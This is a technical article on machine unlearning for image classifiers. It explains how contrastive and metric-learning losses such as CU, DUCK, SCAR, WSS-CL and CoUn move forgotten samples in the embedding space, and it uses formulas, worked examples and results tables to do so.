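# Contrastive and metric-learning losses for machine unlearning, and their effect on the embedding space

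## Machine unlearning and the embedding space

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and most early work on it responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a photograph from a company's servers does not change a network already trained on it. Researchers have since extended the term to other goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) lists among them removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, forgetting copyrighted books, and repairing models whose training data an attacker has poisoned.

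The data to remove is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model carries no trace of the forget set, so the literature treats it as the standard that every other method tries to match. Because training is random, two retraining runs with different seeds end in slightly different weights, so one common formal definition of unlearning compares probabilities. For any set of possible model weights, the probability that unlearning produces weights in that set and the probability that retraining does may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

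Retraining can take too long for a company that receives deletion requests every week. *Contrastive Unlearning*, by Lee, Zhang and colleagues, timed it on Mini-ImageNet, a fairly small image dataset, using ResNet networks (the number in each name is the number of layers). Retraining took 329 minutes for ResNet-18 and 1,473 minutes, about a day, for ResNet-101. The unlearning methods they compared took 5 to 13 minutes on the smaller network and 27 to 76 on the larger. On a different dataset, however, an unlearning method called Fisher forgetting took longer than retraining on every ResNet they tried. *CoUn*, by Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), counts arithmetic operations instead of minutes and reports a smaller gain. In its main comparison, retraining a ResNet-18 took roughly three to five times as many operations as the six methods that needed less computation.

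SISA avoids retraining the whole model. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained the deleted example. The unlearning is exact, but the developer has to set up the shards before training begins, and accuracy depends heavily on how the data was split. Most research therefore focuses on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model's weights to try to bring it close to a model retrained without the deleted data.

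### Encoder, head and clusters

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns an image into a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the image's embedding (also its "features" or "representation"). The classifier head, which is the last layer, holds one weight vector per class. It takes the dot product of the embedding with each vector to get a score for that class, then picks the class with the highest score.

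Embeddings are vectors, so one can measure how close two of them are by the straight-line distance between them or by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many methods rescale every embedding to length one, so that all of them lie on a sphere. Each measure then determines the other, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. The mean embedding of a class is called its class centre.

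Ordinary training produces clusters even though its loss doesn't explicitly reward them. The head can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so the encoder has to put the trucks on one side of a boundary and everything else on the other. Training usually continues long after the network labels every training image correctly. The standard loss, cross-entropy, still penalises the network for giving the right class less than full probability, so it never reaches zero. The easiest way to lower it further is to push each truck's embedding along the truck weight vector and away from the other classes' vectors. This moves all the truck embeddings in the same direction, so they bunch together.

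Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked this across three network designs and seven image datasets. As training continued past zero training error, the spread within each class shrank towards zero, which is the "collapse" in the name. The class centres, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, as far apart as the geometry allows. For C classes, the cosine between any two centres tends to −1/(C−1), which is about −0.11 for ten classes. The head's weight vectors lined up with the centres, and its decisions came to match those made by choosing the class with the nearest centre.

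Embeddings of images outside the training set are more scattered than those of training images. According to Lee and colleagues, they are typically on the correct side of the decision boundary but closer to it, while embeddings of training images are deep inside their class's region. This difference gives unlearning a geometric target, since the embedding of a forgotten example should end up about where it would have been if the model had never trained on that example.

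### Contrastive and metric learning in their ordinary use

Cross-entropy shapes the embeddings indirectly, through the head. Contrastive and metric-learning losses act on the embeddings themselves.

A contrastive loss starts from one example, the anchor. It compares the anchor with a positive, which ought to be similar to it, and with a number of negatives, which ought not to be. When there are no labels, the positive is usually a second copy of the same image, cropped or flipped at random, and the negatives are the other images in the batch. Write s⁺ for the cosine similarity between anchor and positive, and s⁻ for the similarity to each negative. The loss is then

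−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ].

The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss falls as that share approaches one. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. A similarity of 0.9 weighs about 1.1 times as much as a similarity of 0.8 when τ is 1, and about 2.7 times as much when τ is 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates the push on the negatives closest to the anchor. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended the loss to labelled data by counting every image of the anchor's class as a positive, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

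*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) shows that the unlabelled version of the loss separates into two terms as the number of negatives grows very large. The alignment term is lowest when the two copies of each image have identical embeddings, and the uniformity term is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. The uniformity term matters because an encoder could minimise the alignment term by sending every image to the same point, which would make the encoder useless.

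Metric learning pursues similar aims using distances. The classic example is the triplet loss, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used for face recognition in *FaceNet*. It takes an anchor photograph, another of the same person and one of a stranger, and requires the squared distance from the anchor to the matching photograph to be smaller than the squared distance to the stranger by at least a margin, which they set at 0.2. A triplet that misses this margin adds the shortfall to the loss, and any other triplet adds nothing. Schroff and colleagues found that always choosing the hardest strangers early in training could collapse the embedding space, so that the encoder gave the same output for every face. They avoided this by choosing strangers who were close to the anchor but still further away than the matching photograph.

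A metric-learning loss can compare examples with each other or measure the distance from an embedding to a fixed target, such as a class centre. The second form is common in unlearning. Methods such as CU, DUCK, SCAR and CoUn each adapt one of these forms, but they differ in which examples they move in the embedding space and where they move them.

### What retraining does to forgotten data

Where a forgotten example should sit in the embedding space depends on what else was forgotten with it. Class unlearning removes every example of one or more classes. Sample unlearning removes individual examples from any class, say 500 images chosen at random, and leaves many similar ones behind. Triantafillou and colleagues make a related distinction between "untraining", which undoes the effect of the specific examples in the forget set, and "unlearning", which removes the whole concept those examples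 represent. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept, as in class unlearning. Removing 500 random images is untraining, so the model should still classify trucks correctly even if some of those images showed trucks.

Khalil and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model labelled all of its training trucks correctly. They then retrained from scratch without the truck class and tested the new model on the missing trucks. It labelled 69.32% of them automobiles, 13.47% airplanes and 12.60% ships. It assigned fewer than 5% to the six remaining classes, all of which are animals. When they instead left out a random 10% of the training data, the retrained model labelled 97.42% of the removed trucks correctly. It labelled another 1.23% automobiles, and hardly any ships or airplanes.

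A model that has never trained on a particular image of a truck will usually still classify it correctly, provided it has trained on other trucks. After successful sample unlearning, a model should therefore still classify most forgotten examples correctly, and a method that forces them all into wrong classes moves it further from the retrained model. Lee and colleagues point out that pushing accuracy on the forget set well below accuracy on unseen images puts information about the forget set back into the weights, because the model has learned to misclassify those particular images.

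The expected amount of misclassification varies by class. A different network, VGG-16, retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-100 (the same sort of photographs, in a hundred classes), recognised only 49.53% of the removed images of men. It labelled 15.18% of them as women and 10.06% as boys. Men, women and boys look alike in such small images, and many of the original model's correct answers must have come from memorising particular pictures.

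Neural collapse makes class centres equally far apart, but this symmetry probably holds only for classes the network trained on. Trucks have no centre of their own in the retrained model, so the position of their embeddings depends on features they share with other vehicles, such as wheels and windscreens. That would explain why they fall closest to automobiles. Some of this similarity is present before any unlearning. Khalil and colleagues measured the normalised distance from truck embeddings to the retained class centres, and in the original model automobiles were already the nearest at 0.93, against 0.96 for ships and 0.97 for airplanes. In the retrained model the distances were only slightly smaller, at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96, even though the labels would have changed completely if the whole class was removed. The paper's text and table disagree on whether this run removed the whole class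 or a random tenth of the data.

### Accuracy and membership tests

Researchers usually score an unlearned model with three accuracies. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model labels correctly, retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set, and test accuracy is the share for images that were never in the training data. Some papers report "unlearn accuracy", which is 100% minus forget accuracy. Papers also differ in which images they use for forget and retain accuracy. Khalil and colleagues use training images, while Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, use test images from the forgotten and retained classes.

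The fourth common measure is the membership inference attack, which tests whether a given example was in the training data. It relies on models' tendency to be more confident about images they were trained on. If unlearning worked, the attack should give the same results for the forget set as for unseen data. The table gives all four scores for models retrained without a random 10% of the training data. The figures come from Khalil and colleagues, with forget accuracy calculated from their unlearn accuracy. TinyImageNet is a larger dataset with more classes, and ViT is a vision transformer, a different type of network.

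| Dataset and network | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Retain accuracy | Forget set judged "not in training" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.19% | 94.67% | 100.00% | 11.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.74% | 75.56% | 99.98% | 48.44% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66.77% | 67.07% | 99.75% | 40.69% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 61.27% | 61.89% | 99.97% | 61.75% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.84% | 63.82% | 99.98% | 63.73% |

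Forget accuracy and test accuracy agree to within about half a point in the first row and more closely in most of the others, as they should for data the model never trained on. Retain accuracy is close to 100% throughout because these networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. It can therefore stay high even when a method has made the model worse at classifying new images from a retained class, so test accuracy is the better guide to usefulness.

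The attack scores in the table above deserve some suspicion. On CIFAR-10, the attack correctly identified only 11% of the removed images as non-members and classified the rest as training data, although the model had never trained on them. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness, but they report the share of examples that the attack labels as members, so a low score on the forget set is good in their results and bad in the table. Their attack labelled 63% of the removed images as members even for a retrained ResNet-18, compared with 96% of real members. They expect stronger attacks to separate the groups better. Under either convention, the raw score means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's. The attack is close to useless for class unlearning, so Gao and colleagues leave it out. When Khalil and colleagues removed the truck class, every method they tested scored exactly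 100%, as did retraining.

These scores are computed from the head's output, not directly from the embeddings. The head's predictions can stay the same while the clusters behind them shift, as long as no image crosses a boundary. Such shifts matter because people also use embeddings without the original head, to search through images or as the starting point for a new task. They are a particular concern in unlearning because all classes share one encoder. A weight change that moves the trucks may also move the automobiles, an unintended movement known as drift, or it may reduce the variety that keeps classes distinguishable. The question for contrastive and metric-learning losses is whether they can move the forget set, here the trucks, to the automobile cluster without moving the remaining classes or reducing that variety.

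## How the losses move forgotten samples

Most contrastive and metric-learning methods for unlearning add two kinds of loss. A forget term moves the embeddings of the forget set, and a retain term limits the damage to everything else. The methods differ mainly in where the forget term moves the embeddings.

A mixing loss moves forgotten embeddings in among the retained classes. A forgotten truck might end up beside the automobiles, roughly where a model retrained without trucks would put it. A separating loss moves the truck away from all retained data, including the automobiles. CU, DUCK and SCAR use mixing losses, while WSS-CL uses a separating loss. CoUn has no forget term. It changes how the encoder arranges the retained data and relies on the shared weights to move the forget set too.

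| Method | A forgotten truck moves towards | It moves away from | What protects the retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU | Retained images of every other class | Retained trucks, if any remain | Cross-entropy on retained images |
| DUCK | The nearest centre of another class | No explicit target | Cross-entropy on retained images |
| SCAR | The nearest distribution of another class | No explicit target | Matching the original model's outputs on unrelated images |
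| WSS-CL | An altered copy of the same truck | All retained images | Cross-entropy on retained images |
| CoUn | No explicit target | No explicit target | Cross-entropy on retained images |

### Contrasting forgotten images with retained ones

Contrastive unlearning (CU) reverses supervised contrastive learning. Lee and colleagues push a forgotten image's embedding away from those of retained images in its own class and pull it towards those of retained images in other classes. They aim to move it from the middle of its cluster to near the decision boundary, where the embeddings of unseen images tend to lie.

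At each step the algorithm draws one batch from the forget set and an equally large batch from the retain set. Every forgotten image serves in turn as the anchor. The retained batch then divides into a set P of images from the anchor's class and a set N of images from all other classes. Write z for the anchor's embedding, z_p for the embedding of an image in P, and z_a for the embedding of an image in N. The loss for one anchor is

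L(z) = −(1/|N|) Σ_a log [ exp(z·z_a/τ) / Σ_p exp(z·z_p/τ) ].

Here |N| is the number of images in N, τ is the temperature, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.7, and z·z_a is a dot product, which equals the cosine similarity when the embeddings have length one. The loss for a batch is the sum over its anchors. Lee and colleagues follow the usual convention of calling the images in P "positives" and those in N "negatives", even though CU pushes the positives away and pulls the negatives closer.

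The formula is easier to read after splitting the logarithm:

L(z) = log Σ_p exp(z·z_p/τ) − (1/|N|) Σ_a z·z_a/τ.

The term with z_p pushes the anchor away from retained images of its own class. It falls as the anchor becomes less similar to them, and the most similar images count most. The term with z_a pulls the anchor toward images of other classes, and equals its average similarity to them divided by the temperature. Suppose a batch contains two retained trucks, and a forgotten truck has a similarity of 0.9 to each and −0.1, on average, to everything else. Its loss is 2.12. If training lowers the 0.9 to 0.4 and raises the −0.1 to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.98.

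The pull is a plain average, so it gives every image in N the same weight, whether it shows an automobile or a frog. Six of the nine other classes in CIFAR-10 are animals, so in a typical batch about two thirds of the pull on a forgotten truck comes from animals. The retrained model from the previous section labelled fewer than 5% of the forgotten trucks as animals. The truck may still end up among the automobiles, because the encoder already gives trucks and automobiles similar features and a small change in the weights may be enough to merge them.

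The directions of push and pull also depend on which retained images are in the batch. To average out some of this noise, CU contrasts each forget batch with several retained batches in turn, updating the weights after each. Lee and colleagues use four. For sample unlearning, the retained batch must also contain at least one image of the anchor's class, which Khalil and colleagues list among the method's drawbacks. A random batch of 128 almost always meets this requirement with ten equally common classes, but with a hundred it has no image of the anchor's class about 28% of the time, which leaves an empty sum in the formula's denominator.

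Lee and colleagues offer a second version for machines that can only handle small batches. It borrows a device from Momentum Contrast (MoCo), a contrastive learning method that keeps a long queue of embeddings from earlier batches, so that each anchor has many more images to compare with. The loss in this version is

L(z) = −log [ Σ_a exp(z·z_a/τ) / Σ_p exp(z·z_p/τ) ].

The sum over other classes is now inside the logarithm, so the other-class images closest to the anchor pull it hardest. A forgotten truck image is therefore pulled more strongly toward automobiles than toward frogs, which is closer to what retraining does. Lee and colleagues introduce the queue to make small batches workable and don't discuss this difference. They found that the queue helped with batches of 32 and 64 but made unlearning less effective with batches of 128, perhaps because it disturbed too many retained embeddings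 at once.

Class unlearning needs a different loss. If the forget set contains every truck, no retained trucks are left to push away from, so P is empty. Lee and colleagues replace the denominator with the number of images in N:

L(z) = −(1/|N|) Σ_a log [ exp(z·z_a/τ) / |N| ].

They warn that a loss with a pull and no push can be unstable and lead to "representation collapse", without saying whether they mean collapse of the forget set or of the whole space. Dividing by |N| is supposed to damp the pull. It is hard to see how it could. Splitting the logarithm as before gives

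L(z) = log |N| − (1/|N|) Σ_a z·z_a/τ,

and since every retained image belongs to another class, |N| is simply the batch size. The denominator adds the same constant to the loss whatever the embeddings are, so it has no effect on the weight updates. The pull is as strong as it would be without the division. Any restraint has to come from the rest of the algorithm.

Much of that restraint comes from the retain term. The encoder can raise the similarity between a forgotten truck and a retained frog by moving either embedding. CU therefore also moves retained embeddings of the anchor's class slightly away from the anchor, and those of other classes slightly towards it. Ordinary contrastive learning has the same side effect, which helps there because it tightens the clusters, but in unlearning it lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues add that it also weakens the unlearning, because the pushes and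 pulls shrink when the retained embeddings move.

They counter this with ordinary cross-entropy on the same retained batch. The full loss is

L = λ_UL L_UL + λ_CE L_CE,

where L_UL is the contrastive loss summed over the forget batch, L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the retained batch, and the two λ values are weights. For CIFAR-10 the weights were 3 and 1. Lee and colleagues argue that cross-entropy treats each retained image independently and so sends its embedding back in very nearly the original direction. This is plausible for small disturbances, but the loss contains no record of where an embedding used to be. It only rewards a high probability for the right label, and a whole cluster can drift some distance without lowering that probability.

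The contrastive loss for samples goes on falling after a forgotten truck has crossed the decision boundary, so CU also needs a rule for when to stop. After each round, meaning one pass through the forget set, the algorithm tests the current model on a small evaluation set. With C classes, class unlearning ends when

accuracy on test images of the forgotten class ≤ 1/C,

which is the accuracy of random guessing, or 10% for CIFAR-10. A retrained model would score zero, but Lee and colleagues consider zero too strict a condition for stopping. In their CIFAR-10 runs the choice made no difference, because accuracy had already reached zero at the first check. Sample unlearning ends when

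accuracy on the forget set ≤ accuracy on the test set,

with both accuracies taken from the model that is being unlearned. The ideal comparison would be with the retrained model's test accuracy, which nobody has at this point.

### Moving forgotten images to a fixed target

In CU, the target depends on which retained images are in the batch. A metric-learning loss can instead move each forgotten image toward a specific point in the embedding space. *DUCK* ("Distance-based Unlearning via Centroid Kinematics"), by Cotogni, Bonato and colleagues (2023), uses the centre of the nearest wrong class.

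Before unlearning starts, DUCK passes the retain set through the encoder and computes a centre for every class:

c_i = (1/N_i) Σ_j z_j,

where N_i is the number of retained images in class i and the z_j are their embeddings. For each image in a forget batch, the algorithm then measures the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from its embedding z to every centre except that of its own class. It picks the nearest, c*, and adds the distance to the forget loss:

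L_FGT = average over the forget batch of [ 1 − cos(z, c*) ].

The retain loss is cross-entropy on a batch of retained images, and the total is

L = λ₁ L_FGT + λ₂ L_RET.

The forget loss depends only on embeddings, so it changes only the encoder. The retain loss changes both the encoder and the classifier head. Without the retain loss, the embeddings of every class could move along with those of the forgotten images. When Cotogni and colleagues removed it on CIFAR-100, with a random tenth of the data as the forget set, test accuracy fell to about 9%.

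DUCK has no explicit term pushing forgotten samples away from their own class centre, but moving a truck towards the automobile centre usually has that effect because training has placed the centres far apart. Choosing the nearest wrong centre also comes closer to the retrained model's behaviour than CU's average over all other classes. In the original CIFAR-10 model described earlier, automobiles were already the nearest retained class to the trucks, though only by a small margin. Under perfect neural collapse, the centres would be equally far apart and the choice would be arbitrary, so DUCK depends on some classes remaining closer together than others after training.

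DUCK trains in two phases. The "high-forget" phase runs until accuracy on the forget set drops below a target, or for at most ten epochs (full passes through the data). The target is 1% when forgetting a whole class, and the original model's test accuracy when forgetting individual samples. On CIFAR-10, the original model correctly labelled about 99.5% of the forget set and 88.5% of the test set, so DUCK could stop once about one in nine forgotten images had moved into another class. The remaining images will have moved too, but not far enough to change their predicted labels.

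The "low-forget" phase then restores the accuracy lost on the retained classes. It lasts two epochs and multiplies the weight of the forget loss by 0.1 for class unlearning and by 0.3 for sample unlearning. (The paper names λ₂ as the weight to reduce, but in its formula the forget loss has weight λ₁, which must be the one intended.) Cotogni and colleagues keep a weak forget term so that the forgotten embeddings stay in place while cross-entropy restores accuracy. Without this term, the phase would be plain fine-tuning on the retain set, and the embeddings of the forgotten trucks might move back.

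DUCK computes its centres once, at the start of unlearning. If the automobile cluster then drifts, the forgotten truck samples keep moving towards its old position, and cross-entropy doesn't prevent this.

A centre also contains no information about the shape of a class. Some clusters are long and thin, and a point far from the centre may still be typical of the class if it lies along the cluster's length. *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?*, by Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta, proposes SCAR, a method that takes shape into account. SCAR also doesn't need the retain set during unlearning, which matters when a company no longer has its training data, or when the retain set is so large that going through it again would take too long.

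SCAR represents each class by the mean μ and the covariance matrix S of its embeddings. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate of the embedding varies within the class and how far pairs of coordinates vary together. The distance from an embedding z to the class is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Ŝ⁻¹ (z − μ) ],

where Ŝ is a normalised version of S. This distance counts a step as short if it runs in a direction in which the class itself varies a lot. For example, take an embedding with only two coordinates, scaled to the same variance and with a correlation of 0.8. A step in the direction in which both rise together counts one third as much as an equally long step at right angles to it.

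Two adjustments make the distance usable. The first concerns the number of images. A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 coordinates, but CIFAR-100 has only about 500 training images per class, too few to determine a 512-by-512 covariance matrix. The matrix then has no inverse. Bonato and colleagues fix this with covariance shrinkage, which blends in a simple matrix:

S + γ₀V₀I + γ₁V₁(1 − I).

V₀ is the average variance of a coordinate, V₁ is the average covariance of a pair of coordinates, and γ₀ and γ₁ set the strength of the adjustment. I is the identity matrix, so the V₀ term affects only the diagonal entries and the V₁ term only the off-diagonal ones.

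The other adjustment makes distances to different classes comparable. Mahalanobis distances to a widely spread class are smaller than distances to a compact one, so forgotten images from all over the embedding space would move toward the spread-out class. SCAR divides each entry of the covariance matrix by the standard deviations of its two coordinates, which turns it into a correlation matrix. The distance then reflects how coordinates vary together but no longer how widely each one varies. Bonato and colleagues also raise the features to a chosen power, a standard transformation that brings the feature distribution closer to a bell curve.

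SCAR's forget loss then resembles DUCK's. For each forgotten image, SCAR finds the nearest class distribution, excluding the image's own class. The loss is the average Mahalanobis distance from the images to these distributions. Using Mahalanobis distance may matter less than SCAR's design suggests. When Bonato and colleagues substituted cosine distance on CIFAR-100, their combined score for forgetting and accuracy hardly changed, although unlearning took about 22% longer. Euclidean distance did noticeably worse for sample unlearning.

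Without retained images, SCAR can't use cross-entropy to protect the other classes. It uses distillation instead, a technique that trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. The original model, frozen, acts as the teacher, and the inputs are images from an unrelated collection, such as 10,000 random pictures from ImageNet. For each picture, let p be the teacher's class probabilities, adjusted by a temperature, and q those of the model being unlearned. The loss is

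½ KL(q ‖ p) + ½ KL(p ‖ q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. The paper calls this loss the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that quantity compares p and q with their average, and the printed formula compares them directly with each other.

Unrelated pictures can protect a classifier's knowledge of CIFAR-100. Bonato and colleagues attribute this to the confident predictions that networks often make about images unlike anything in their training data. An ImageNet picture may produce an embedding in the middle of a CIFAR-100 cluster, so keeping the output for that picture steady helps keep that region of the space steady. The pictures need recognisable content. Subsets of ImageNet and of COCO, another photograph collection, worked about equally well, but with random noise,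 accuracy on the retained classes dropped from about 72% to 17%.

Distillation constrains the outputs, so like cross-entropy it lets clusters move as long as predictions stay the same. In class unlearning it also seems to conflict with the forget loss, because the teacher still recognises trucks, and distilling on any picture it labels "truck" trains the new model to keep the class. A variant called SCAR self-forget has the original model label the unrelated collection, then uses the pictures labelled "truck" in place of the forget set and the rest for distillation. It needs only the name of the class to forget, but it doesn't work for sample unlearning, which requires the individual images.

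SCAR is therefore "retain-free" only in the sense that it doesn't need the retained images. It still needs the mean and covariance of every class, which the developer has to store when first training the model. A developer who didn't keep these statistics would need the training data to compute them.

SCAR stops when forget accuracy reaches a target or after a fixed maximum number of epochs, whichever comes first. The target is zero for class unlearning and the original model's test accuracy for sample unlearning.

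### Pushing the forget set away from all retained data

In *WSS-CL*, Tran and Le (2025) instead try to make a forgotten image, such as one of a truck, unlike any retained image, whatever the retained image's class.

The method has two stages. The first works on the model's outputs and uses only the forget set. It minimises

KL( P(y|x) ‖ uniform ),

where P(y|x) is the model's probability for each class y given the forgotten image x, and the uniform distribution gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. (The abstract speaks of maximising a divergence, but the formula and its explanation call for minimising it.) The loss is log K when the model is certain of one class and zero when it considers all classes equally likely. A retrained model has no reason to behave like this, since it favours the classes that a forgotten truck resembles.

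The second stage uses a contrastive loss. For each forgotten image x, the algorithm makes an altered copy x′, for instance by cropping or flipping it. The copy acts as the positive, and every retained image x_r in the batch acts as a negative:

L_forget = −log [ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) / ( exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) + Σ_r exp(sim(x, x_r)/τ) ) ].

Here sim is a similarity between embeddings, such as the cosine, and the temperature τ is 1.4. This is the ordinary contrastive loss with an unusual choice of negatives. It pulls a forgotten image and its copy together and pushes the image away from both retained trucks and retained automobiles. The high temperature spreads the push fairly evenly. A retained image with a similarity of 0.9 repels the forgotten image only about 1.8 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio would be nearly 3,000.

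Tran and Le expect the forgotten images to become "uniformly scattered in feature space", but their loss doesn't obviously produce this. In standard contrastive learning, embeddings spread out because every other image in the batch is a negative. In WSS-CL, forgotten images never act as negatives for each other, so the contrastive term would be just as low if they all moved to the same empty region, far from the retained data, as if they had scattered. An observer could easily recognise such a cluster as the forgotten data.

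Cross-entropy on the retain set, alternating with the contrastive loss, protects the retained classes. Tran and Le also limit which weights can change. They compute the gradient g of the forget loss with respect to each weight, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Each weight then receives a score between zero and one,

s = |2(σ(g) − 0.5)|,

where σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when g is zero. The algorithm multiplies each weight's update by its score. A weight with a gradient of 2 keeps about 76% of its update, and one with a gradient of 0.1 keeps about 5%. Weights that have little to do with the forgotten images therefore stay almost unchanged. The idea comes from SalUn, an earlier unlearning method with a hard threshold that either allows a weight to change or freezes it. Tran and Le's gradual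 version avoids the abrupt cut-off, but it slows down all learning when gradients are small.

### Disturbing only the retained data

CU, DUCK, WSS-CL and SCAR (except its self-forget variant) need the forget set. That set may no longer be available, for example when several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records and one leaves with its data. CoUn, by Khalil and colleagues, uses only the retain set.

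The algorithm takes a batch of N retained images and makes two altered copies of each. Let z_n and z′_n be the embeddings of the two copies of image n. The contrastive loss for z_n is

l(z_n) = −log [ exp(z_n·z′_n/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_n·z′_j/τ) ],

where j runs over all images in the batch. The algorithm computes the same quantity for z′_n, adds the two and averages over the batch to get L_CL. The total loss is

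L = L_CE + λ L_CL,

with L_CE the cross-entropy on the first set of copies and λ a weight. The forget set doesn't appear anywhere.

CoUn's contrastive term ignores labels, so it treats every other image in the batch as a negative, even those of the same class. In a batch of 256 images from ten classes, each truck has about 25 other trucks among its negatives. Khalil and colleagues call these false negatives. The loss pushes trucks away from other trucks, and some of them move towards similar images of other classes, so that clusters start to overlap. Researchers in contrastive learning call this "cluster collision" and usually try to avoid it, but CoUn makes use of it. The effect is probably strongest at low temperatures, because the loss then mainly pushes away the most similar negatives, and in a trained classifier those are images of the same class. This may partly explain why CoUn worked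 best with a temperature of 0.1.

Cross-entropy undoes the collision for retained images. If a retained truck's embedding moves towards the automobiles, cross-entropy uses its label to correct it. A forgotten truck goes through the same encoder, so changes in the weights move its embedding in much the same way, but its label is no longer in the loss to correct the movement. Its embedding drifts towards the retained images it most resembles. In class unlearning, those images have to belong to another class. In sample unlearning, they are often other trucks, in which case the forgotten truck stays in the truck cluster, as it would after retraining.

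The two terms need careful balancing, because if λ is too large, cross-entropy can't hold the retained clusters together and the model loses accuracy. The results also depend on how strongly the algorithm alters the images. Khalil and colleagues found that the same random crops and flips as in the original training worked best. Stronger alterations packed the forgotten embeddings into tighter clusters, while very mild ones hardly moved them.

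It is less clear how much of the movement comes from the contrastive term, because fine-tuning on the retain set with cross-entropy alone also moves forgotten images. When Khalil and colleagues removed the truck class from CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning put 70.29% of the trucks in the automobile class and CoUn put 69.60% there, compared with 69.32% for the retrained model. The contrastive term adds little in that setting. It could help more in sample unlearning, where plain fine-tuning tends to leave the model too accurate on the forgotten images.

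### Should a forgotten image leave its cluster?

Khalil and colleagues object that CU forces forgotten images out of clusters where many of them belong. Their evidence is the retrained model described earlier, which still recognised nearly all of the removed trucks when other trucks remained in the training data. A loss that pushes every forgotten truck away from the retained trucks is designed to produce a different result. They expect CU to make the model misclassify too many forgotten images and to harm its accuracy in general, since unseen trucks have embeddings in the same region. CoUn only loosens the clusters, so each image can stay in its cluster or move out.

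The objection doesn't apply to class unlearning, where a retrained model has no truck cluster and every forgotten truck has to go somewhere else. For sample unlearning, Lee and colleagues partly answer it with their stopping rule. They want the model to treat forgotten images as unseen, "not to completely misclassify them", and CU stops as soon as accuracy on the forget set is no higher than on test images. They reject going further because deliberate errors would also reveal information about the forget set. With 500 images to forget and batches of 128, CU checks accuracy after every 16 weight updates, which leaves limited room for overshooting.

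The rule limits how many forgotten images end up with the wrong label, but not which ones. A retrained model mostly fails on unusual images that the original could label only by memorising them. CU pushes typical and unusual trucks alike. The unusual ones may cross the boundary first if they started closer to it, but long training packs all the images of a class tightly together, which leaves little difference between them. Images that haven't crossed when CU stops have still moved away from the retained trucks, perhaps further than retraining would have put them.

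The rule's reference point also moves, because it compares accuracy on the forget set with the test accuracy of the same, partly unlearned model. If unlearning has damaged the model, test accuracy falls, and CU has to push forget accuracy down further. A model that has become equally bad at both would pass. DUCK and SCAR avoid this by using the original model's test accuracy as a fixed threshold. This threshold can be too high, because a model retrained on less data can be less accurate than the original. In Cotogni and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the retrained model scored 84.1% on test images and the original 88.5%, so a method that stopped at the original's accuracy would leave forget accuracy about four points too high.

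The objection to CU also applies to DUCK and SCAR, since both move every forgotten image towards a wrong class and rely on stopping in time. CoUn avoids this objection but gives up direct control. It runs for a fixed 50 epochs, and a developer can't check how far the forgotten images have moved without the forget set.

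## What the mathematics predicts for the embedding space

The losses are short formulas, so we can calculate which way each one pushes an embedding and where the push ends. The calculations below treat every embedding as a point that can move freely. In a real network, training changes weights that each affect thousands of embeddings at once, so the results give the direction of the push but not the exact path.

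### The push on a forgotten image

Gradient descent moves an embedding z in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For CU's sample loss, that step is

−∂L/∂z = (1/τ) [ (1/|N|) Σ_a z_a − Σ_p w_p z_p ], with w_p = exp(z·z_p/τ) / Σ_q exp(z·z_q/τ),

where p and q both run over the retained images of the anchor's class. The weights w_p add up to one. The step therefore points away from a weighted average of the image's own class, in which the closest images count most, and towards the plain average of all other classes.

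For example, suppose three classes have their centres on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, every retained image lies exactly on its class centre, and the temperature is 0.5. The first class has its centre at (1, 0), and the other two centres average to (−0.5, 0). The step for a forgotten image of the first class is then (−1.5, 0)/0.5 = (−3, 0), wherever the image is. If embeddings have length one, only the part of the step along the circle moves the image, and at angle θ that part is 3 sin θ.

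The table follows an image that starts at 10 degrees. It also includes CU's queue version, which gives more weight to the closest images of other classes, and DUCK, whose sideways pull is sin(120° − θ). Each method scales its loss by its own weight, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Angle | Where the image is | CU | CU with queue | DUCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | Near its own centre | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
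| 60° | On the class boundary | 2.60 | 3.38 | 0.87 |
| 90° | Inside the neighbouring class | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 120° | On the neighbour's centre | 2.60 | 1.81 | 0.00 |
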